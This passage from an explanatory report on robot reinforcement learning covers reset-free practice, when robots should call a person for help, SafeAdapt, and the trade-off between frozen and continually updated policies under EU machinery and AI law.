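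Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 with a simulated hand that had to move an object to a target. The hand kept the object close to the target during training but did badly when tests began with the object elsewhere. A reset policy that always returns to one starting state only partly solves this, since the main policy then practises mostly from that state.

The R3L system alternates the main policy with a "perturbation controller", which earns reward for putting the scene into states the robot has rarely experienced. The main policy then has to complete the task from wherever the perturbation controller stops. A classifier trained on example images of the finished task supplies the main policy's reward.

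Researchers left a real three-fingered hand to practise alone with a single camera. It learned to turn a valve to a target angle after 17 hours and to slide beads along a rod after 5. In tests, it succeeded from nearly all starting positions. This is good evidence that a physical robot can practise for most of a day without help, but these objects made it much easier because they stay within reach whatever the hand does to them. The researchers tested a loose object only in simulation.

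*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* introduced EARL in 2021, a benchmark that measures how well algorithms perform as resets become rarer. In its model, there is a small probability $\epsilon$ at every step that somebody resets the robot and the scene, so a reset comes every $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Standard training resets every 100 to 1,000 steps. The benchmark treats a reset every 100,000 to 1 million steps, or every few hours to few days, as reasonable for a real robot. Under these conditions, both standard algorithms and those designed to work without resets performed poorly and often got stuck in one part of the state space.

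The benchmark also separates two ways to score a robot that learns without resets. "Deployment" evaluation measures how good the policy is after practice, so broken crockery along the way does not lower the score. "Continuing" evaluation averages the reward over the robot's whole working life:

$$\lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

For a cleaning robot, deployment evaluation tests whether it can clean a messy home, and continuing evaluation measures how clean the home is while the robot practises. A householder would care about the second score because they live there during that time, but damage affects the score only if the reward accounts for it.

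In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to predict the results of their actions and practise mostly on those predictions. Their two methods beat earlier algorithms for learning without resets on seven of eight tasks. Because a robot that explores freely can spend most of its time in places irrelevant to the task, their main method sends it back and forth between starting states and goals, with periods of exploration in between. Yang and colleagues still test each policy from a reset state, so their scores also leave out anything that goes wrong during practice.

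### When to ask for help

Somebody normally has to watch a practising robot to notice when it is stuck. Xie and colleagues designed PAINT, a method in which the robot learns to recognise irreversible states and then calls a person. The person resets the scene and labels some of the states the robot visited as reversible or irreversible.

A person can find when the robot became irreversibly stuck without labelling every state, which would take too long. If the robot could still have recovered at some moment, it could also have recovered at every earlier moment. If it was irreversibly stuck, it remained stuck until help came. Checking the middle of the recording therefore settles one half, and the person can repeat the process on the other half. For a recording of 10,000 steps, the person needs at most 14 checks.

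The labels train a classifier that decides when to call for help. They also change the reward. An action that leads to a reversible state keeps its normal reward, while one that leads to an irreversible state earns slightly less than the lowest normal reward, $R_{\min} - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the size of the extra penalty. Because the robot stays stuck, it keeps earning that amount, and the total is

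$$\frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

If normal rewards range from 0 to 1, with a penalty of $\epsilon = 0.1$ for each step spent stuck and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, getting stuck permanently has a value of −10. Staying free but doing nothing useful has a value of 0, so the robot has an incentive to avoid getting stuck.

Xie and colleagues prove that the policy loses little if the classifier is accurate enough. The loss is at most $2\delta(R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ is the classifier's largest error in any state. With the same numbers, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 220, which is twice the difference between the best and worst possible returns. The proof gives no practical assurance at that accuracy, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

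In simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. The table converts this and other figures to hourly rates, assuming ten steps per second for those given in steps.

| Setting | Interventions | Per hour of robot time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with resets | One per 100 to 1,000 steps | 36 to 360 |
| PAINT, simulated | About 100 in 3 million steps | 1.2 |
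| Range that *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* considers reasonable | One per 100,000 to 1 million steps | 0.04 to 0.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real hand turning a valve | None in 17 hours | 0 |
| Telrandhe and Sharma, real arm, no retry limit | 5 in 30.9 minutes | 9.7 |
| Telrandhe and Sharma, real arm, help after two failures in a row | 6 in 20.1 minutes | 17.9 |

The counts for the real arm appear to include setting up the cube at the start of each session. Without these set-ups, the rates would fall to about 4 and 12 an hour. Even at 4 an hour, a robot that only moves a cube would need more than 30 calls in an eight-hour day. The 96-robot study has no comparable rate because operators reset the scene after every attempt.

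The arm that asked for help after two failures in a row did not save any robot time. Its place policy was as likely to succeed on a retry as on any other attempt, so calling a person gained nothing. Telrandhe and Sharma propose a rule that compares the benefit of a call with its price. Let $p_{\text{now}}$ be the chance that another attempt succeeds from the current state, and $p_{\text{fresh}}$ the chance after a person resets the scene. On their arm, a success took about 50 seconds of robot time and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time. The robot should ask for help only if

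$$\big(p_{\text{fresh}} - p_{\text{now}}\big) \times 50 \;>\; \lambda_h \times 8.8$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the value of a second of the person's time, measured in seconds of robot time. If the two are equally valuable, a reset must raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. When the researchers applied the rule to their logs, it never asked for help at any of ten decision points. They haven't yet run it on the robot.

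In a home, the result depends heavily on $\lambda_h$. If a second of the owner's time is worth more than about six seconds of the robot's, the right-hand side exceeds 50 and the robot never calls for help, even when another attempt is certain to fail. The rule also includes only time, not the damage another attempt might do. A robot holding a slipping glass should ask for help sooner than one that has dropped a sponge, even if their chances of success are the same.

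There is some theoretical reason to hope that resets become rarer over time. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) presents an algorithm whose total number of resets grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, under certain assumptions about the environment. A robot that needed 10 resets in its first 100 episodes would then need about 100 in its first 10,000, so the rate would fall from 10% to 1%. The proof requires that some policy can avoid a reset from every state in which an episode begins. It also doesn't account for how much harm each reset involves.

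### One attempt and no rescue

Sometimes no person can reach the robot to help it. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must fetch an object from a collapsed building. The robot has experience of the building from before the disaster, but the debris is new. The paper calls this setting single-life reinforcement learning. The robot has one long attempt, with no resets or help, and may receive no reward until it succeeds. The aim is to finish the task once, not to produce a policy that can repeat it.

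Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the original training in the new situation, often fails when nothing resets the robot. Once the robot is in an unfamiliar state, it can badly misjudge which actions are promising and may wander indefinitely. The QWALE method gives the robot an extra reward for returning to states like those that led to success before.

To do this, QWALE trains a network called a discriminator to tell states in the robot's earlier data from states in the current attempt. Let $q(s)$ be the discriminator's estimate that state $s$ comes from the earlier data. The robot learns from the reward

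$$r'(s) = r(s) - \log\big(1 - q(s)\big)$$

The extra term grows as the robot's current state looks more like the earlier data. Those data also include aimless or failed behaviour, so QWALE weights each earlier state by $\exp(Q - b)$ when it trains the discriminator. $Q$ is the earlier state's estimated value on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the value of the robot's current state. An earlier state with a value of 0.9 counts about 2.2 times as much as one with a value of 0.1. This gives the robot an incentive to return to familiar states, especially those close to the goal.

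The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten in four simulated tasks. Each run could last up to 200,000 steps.

| Task and what was new | Fine-tuning | QWALE |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug from a new starting position | 7 | 9 |
| Crossing an open plane in a strong side wind | 1 | 8 |
| Running over hurdles | 5 | 10 |
| Closing a microwave and a cabinet in one attempt | 6 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues report a 20–60% improvement over existing methods. In these counts the improvement varies more, from two to seven extra successes in ten runs per task. With so few runs, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

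The "single-life" experiments are less dangerous than their name suggests, because they assume that the robot can recover from any mistake. In the hurdles task, for example, the runner was built to be able to get up again after flipping over. On average, QWALE took between 44,000 and 80,000 steps to finish, counting failed runs as 200,000. At ten steps a second, that is roughly one to two hours of trial and error. In a collapsed building, a robot could fall down a shaft in the first minute. QWALE helps a robot that is lost, but it cannot recognise an action that would destroy the robot or injure a survivor.

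### A trial in occupied homes

Researchers have tested most of these methods only in simulation, and the physical robots that practised on their own handled only a cube, a valve and a row of beads. A convincing test would put practising robots in ordinary homes for several months, with loose, breakable objects and people nearby. Researchers would need to log the cause and duration of every rescue, and every breakage, spill and unwanted contact with a person.

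A safety test should compare the accident rate during practice with the rate during normal work by the same robots, because some accidents would happen even without practice. To show with 95% confidence that serious accidents occur less than once per 1,000 hours of practice, the robots would need to practise for about 3,000 hours without one. Fifty robots practising for two hours a day would reach that total in a month.

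The researchers could also check the robots' estimates of whether they can recover. If the estimates are accurate, about ten of every 1,000 actions rated at a 99% chance of recovery should lead to a state the robot cannot get out of. The first days in each new home would be the most informative, since the rooms and objects would be least like those the robot had learned from. If the estimates were accurate from the first day and rescues became rarer without more breakages, robots could reasonably practise where they work. If the estimates became accurate only after the robot had broken a few things in each home, developers should keep practice in simulators and test rooms, or limit it to soft objects in an empty room.

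## Whether an ageing policy or a changing one is the greater risk

A developer who freezes a policy can test the exact network that customers will use, but the tests cover only the robot and its surroundings as they were at the time. Regular updates can allow for a worn knee or a rearranged kitchen, but each one produces a network with no record of use. The disagreement over which approach is riskier is about how fast a frozen policy gets worse, how often an update does damage, and who gets hurt in each case.

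Behdin and colleagues reject the argument that testing makes a fixed policy safer. They write that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative", because a policy that never changes either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation.

The appeal to that literature is weak. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) notes that methods for safe training on a single task do not directly address what happens when somebody later adapts the finished policy to another task. Human intervention can also sometimes help. A technician who replaces a worn knee joint brings the robot closer to the condition in which engineers tested it, without changing the policy. But servicing cannot undo a change in the household, so it addresses only part of the policy's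 ageing.

Ageing is also harder to notice than a bad update. If a home robot attempts 100 tasks a day and its failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, it will fail three times every two days instead of twice, a change hardly any owner would notice. A faulty update that raised the rate to 20% would cause 20 failures a day. The owner would probably complain within hours, but by then every other robot in the fleet might have the same fault.

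### What can go wrong in an update

A robot that keeps learning after deployment has to try actions it does not currently rate as best, or it will not discover better ones. If it takes ten actions a second and 1% of them are random, it makes 360 random movements an hour. Most would be small and harmless, but some would happen while the robot was carrying a hot drink and could scald someone.

Training can also erase an old skill while adding a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The robot's actions depend on many of the same weights, so an adjustment that improves its grip on wet boots may change how it handles a wine glass. Recent data will not show the loss if the robot has not used the skill lately. For example, a fleet that trains through the winter could forget how to move around an open patio door without anyone noticing until summer. Mixing earlier data into training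 reduced this risk for the 16-robot fleet.

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks trained with standard deep-learning methods gradually lose this ability, called plasticity, over long sequences of tasks, until they learn no better than a shallow network. A robot with this problem would have the risks of a changing policy and would still fall behind its surroundings. Engineers who retrain a fleet centrally can avoid much of the problem by starting each time from the original network.

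Behdin and colleagues attribute forgetting and loss of plasticity to particular learning algorithms, and hold that these difficulties do not affect whether a problem calls for continual learning. But a robot still has to run some particular algorithm. Their rusting pendulum experiment is little reassurance because its learner was not a deep network. It estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of fixed features, so it had no learned features to lose. They also cite Degris and colleagues, who found that two very common training algorithms, RMSProp and Adam, were unsuitable for adjusting their own step sizes in a simple continual problem.

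### SafeAdapt and the limits of its guarantee

SafeAdapt, the method that Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, addresses forgetting by proving that an updated policy is still safe on its old task. It works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a rule that labels each action in each state of the old task as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state.
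2. A program lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there.
3. The program finds a range around each weight of the tested policy. Any combination of weights within these ranges must still choose a safe action in every listed state.
4. The policy trains on the new task by an ordinary method. After each adjustment, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

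If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the list of tested weights and $\alpha$ the list of permitted changes, the new weights $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha$$

The proof requires the policy to give its safe actions a combined probability above $M/(1+M)$ in every listed state, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If $M$ is 2, for example, the safe actions must together have a probability above 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. To check this for a whole range of weights at once, the program carries upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer.

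The guarantee assumes that the number of states and actions is finite, every listed state has at least one safe action, the original policy is already safe by the required margin, and the deployed policy always takes its most probable action. Because of the last assumption, the guarantee does not cover a robot while it explores by trying random actions.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, a program must cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Elastic weight consolidation, the main rival method, penalises but does not forbid changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

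| Policy | Dangerous states handled safely, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary further training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The frozen policy failed completely once the holes moved. Ordinary training fixed that failure but made the policy worse at the old task. A policy that acted correctly in 88% of the dangerous states still completed only 10% of episodes safely, because one wrong step on its usual route was enough to make an episode unsafe.

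The other game, Poisoned Apple, produced the opposite pattern. The two rival methods chose an unsafe action in about 7% of the old task's dangerous states, yet all their episodes were safe, apparently because their routes avoided those states. A developer who tested only complete episodes would have missed the fault, and a household robot with the same fault might act unsafely if it were pushed off its usual route.

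SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task, so it doesn't limit how often the program fails while learning the new one. In a home where the furniture has moved for good, a guarantee for the old layout is of little use. It would be more useful where old conditions return, as they do with the seasons, or where one policy is used in many homes.

The method is also far from working on a real robot. A four-by-four grid has only 16 positions, so the dangerous ones can be listed, but nobody can list every dangerous camera image. On larger lakes, up to eight by eight, SafeAdapt remained safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted ranges may contain no policy that performs well on either task, and they leave continuous states and actions to future work.

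They also warn that a safety filter can hide forgetting. If an update makes a policy forget how to avoid the stairs, the filter may stop the robot every time, so no accidents are recorded. Engineers should therefore compare how often the filter intervenes before and after each update.

### A comparison with invented figures

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the risk of leaving a policy to age trades off against the risk of updating it. Suppose a newly updated policy fails at 1% of its tasks, and the rate rises by half a percentage point a month as the home and robot change. A good update returns the rate to 1%. A faulty update adds 19 percentage points to the rate for a quarter of a month, until engineers replace it with a good one.

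Let $T$ be the number of months between updates and $q$ the share of updates that are faulty. The average failure rate, in percent, is

$$1 + \frac{0.5\,T}{2} + \frac{19 \times 0.25 \times q}{T}$$

The middle term is the average effect of ageing, which grows with the time between updates. The last term is the effect of faulty updates, which shrinks as updates become rarer.

| Share of updates that are faulty | Average failure rate, monthly updates | Average failure rate, half-yearly updates |
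|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 2.50% |
| 5% | 1.49% | 2.54% |
| 10% | 1.73% | 2.58% |
| 32% | 2.77% | 2.75% |
| 50% | 3.63% | 2.90% |

Monthly updates are better than never updating unless about 32% or more of the updates are faulty. Over a long working life, never updating is much worse. After five years without updates, the failure rate would be 31%, and the average over those five years would be 16%. Even if every monthly update were faulty, the average would be only 6%.

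These results support Behdin and colleagues, but they depend heavily on the assumed speed of ageing. If the failure rate rose by only 0.05 points a month, half-yearly updates would be better whenever more than about 3% of updates were faulty. The steady rise in the failure rate is also a guess, since a policy could work well for two years and then fail suddenly when a joint loosens.

A fault rate near 32% could be realistic for untested updates, since nine of the 30 grasping policies that Julian and colleagues retrained did worse than the original, though some may have done so only by chance. A developer who tested the policies would have discarded the worst of them. Without such tests, frequent updating could lose most of its advantage.

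### When failures injure people

The calculation counts every failure equally, whether the robot drops a sponge or falls on a child. Suppose that one in 100 of the extra failures from a faulty update injures someone, that failures from ageing injure nobody, and that an injury counts as much as 10,000 failed tasks. On average, each extra failure from a faulty update then counts as about 101 failed tasks, and the break-even point falls from 32% of updates to about 0.3%, or one in 320.

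By the $3/n$ rule, a developer would need about 960 harmless updates in a row to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1 in 320 updates. At one update a month, that would take 80 years. A larger fleet would not shorten this time, because sending the same update to more robots does not increase the number of updates tested.

The result changes again if ageing injures people too:

| Failures from ageing that injure someone | Share of faulty updates at which monthly and half-yearly updating are equally harmful |
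|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 100, the same as for faulty updates | 32% |

The greater risk depends on whether updates or ageing cause the more dangerous failures, which probably differs between machines. When an arm bolted to a kitchen counter ages, its failures are mostly missed grasps, which seldom hurt anyone, so its owner can wait for a well-tested update. A humanoid with a worn knee may fall on somebody, so leaving both its policy and its knee alone is no safer than a cautious update. An update trained on a reward that ignores collisions deserves particular suspicion.

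### Testing and releasing updates in stages

Developers do not have to choose between a policy that never changes and one that changes every minute. They can treat each update as a new product:

1. Retrain the policy on a computer away from the robots, using recent experience together with older data.
2. Test the new policy on old cases, including past accidents, rare conditions and the seasons missing from the recent data.
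3. Release it to a few robots while people check the results.
4. Keep the previous version on every robot, so that engineers can restore it at once. Software engineers call this a rollback.

For the tests on old cases, engineers need a simulator or a test room as well as recorded sensor readings. They can use the readings to work out what the new policy would do first, but not what would happen next.

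Behdin and colleagues recommend some of the same precautions, including continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. They also suggest disturbing the rewards and observations during development to test how the system responds. But they advise treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which conflicts with reliable rollback because engineers can only restore a version that somebody has kept.

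Releasing an update in stages greatly limits the damage from an obvious fault. Suppose 1,000 robots each attempt 100 tasks a day. The faulty update in the invented example would cause about 142,500 extra failures if it ran on all of them for a quarter of a month, but only about 1,425 if it ran on ten. There would be fewer still if the engineers reacted on the first day, when they would see about 200 failures from those ten robots instead of the usual ten.

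The trial keeps the other 990 robots on their old policy for an extra quarter of a month, which raises their average failure rate by about 0.125 points. If all failures count equally and the trial catches every fault, the delay is worthwhile once more than about 2.6% of updates are faulty. The threshold is far lower if faulty updates injure people.

Rare but serious faults are harder to catch. If an update raises the accident rate from one in 100,000 tasks to one in 10,000, ten robots attempting about 7,500 tasks during the trial will have a 47% chance of no accident. The developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is therefore safer to release the update in several steps, perhaps to ten robots, then 50, then 200, and to count near misses as well as accidents. A rollback restores the old weights but does not undo damage or injuries that the update has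 already caused.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a special conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets the safety requirements, for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A robot with a learning policy and a separate, fixed safety filter would apparently avoid that procedure if the policy performs no safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to exclude learning from the safety system.

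Other requirements cover the whole control system. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must also prevent changes to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazard, including changes the robot makes itself while learning. Read strictly, this is very hard to meet for a robot that rewrites its own weights, because nobody can inspect every change in advance.

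The record-keeping rules also suit staged releases better than constant learning. Control systems must be able to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and self-evolving machines must keep data on software-based safety decisions for one year.

The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" technically, so it is unclear which systems these rules cover. Intertek suggests the term covers more than many technologists assume. If it includes any component that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, even a frozen failure detector could need the special assessment.

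Scheduled updates probably do not count as a "substantial modification" under the Regulation. That term covers a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk requiring certain new protective measures. A manufacturer plans its own monthly updates, though it may not foresee what each one does. Its original risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the way the robot's behaviour is intended to evolve.

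The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took a similar approach in 2024. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires developers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

For machinery, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, removed most of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. It requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational-risk body, the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework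 for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

The amendment did not postpone the Machinery Regulation, and a later paper on the Northern Ireland Assembly website still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. The new AI requirements may not apply for up to 18 months after that.

Some household robots may fall outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they are covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. It does not define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes is one.

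Technical standards for machine learning have been slow to arrive. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and reported that no released standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. Established standards apply to rules that programmers have written, but a learned system gets its rules from data, so an assessor also has to examine the data and the training process. The late arrival of standards is still one of the reasons given in the 2026 amendment for delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties.

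### A trial that compares the two risks

The published trials of real robots are too short to measure how fast a policy ages. A better test would place several hundred robots in ordinary homes for at least two years and assign them at random to three groups. All three groups would receive the same regular servicing. One would keep its original policy, one would get staged updates every month, and one would get them every six months. People would check a random sample of tasks and record every injury, breakage and collision, along with the age of the policy.

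Comparing rates of serious accidents would take far longer than comparing rates of ordinary failures. A 90% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 1.5% would require about 10,400 tasks per group, which 100 robots could complete in little more than a day. Distinguishing one serious accident per 100,000 tasks from two would require about 3.2 million tasks per group, or roughly ten and a half months with 100 robots in each. Both task counts are minimums, because tasks in the same home are not independent.

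The developer would also need to record how many updates failed their tests, how many faults reached customers, and how long each took to detect. If serious accidents became more common as policies aged, even on well-serviced robots, and did not increase after updates, ageing would be the greater risk. If accidents clustered in the weeks after updates while serviced robots with frozen policies stayed safe, developers should update less often and put more effort into maintenance.
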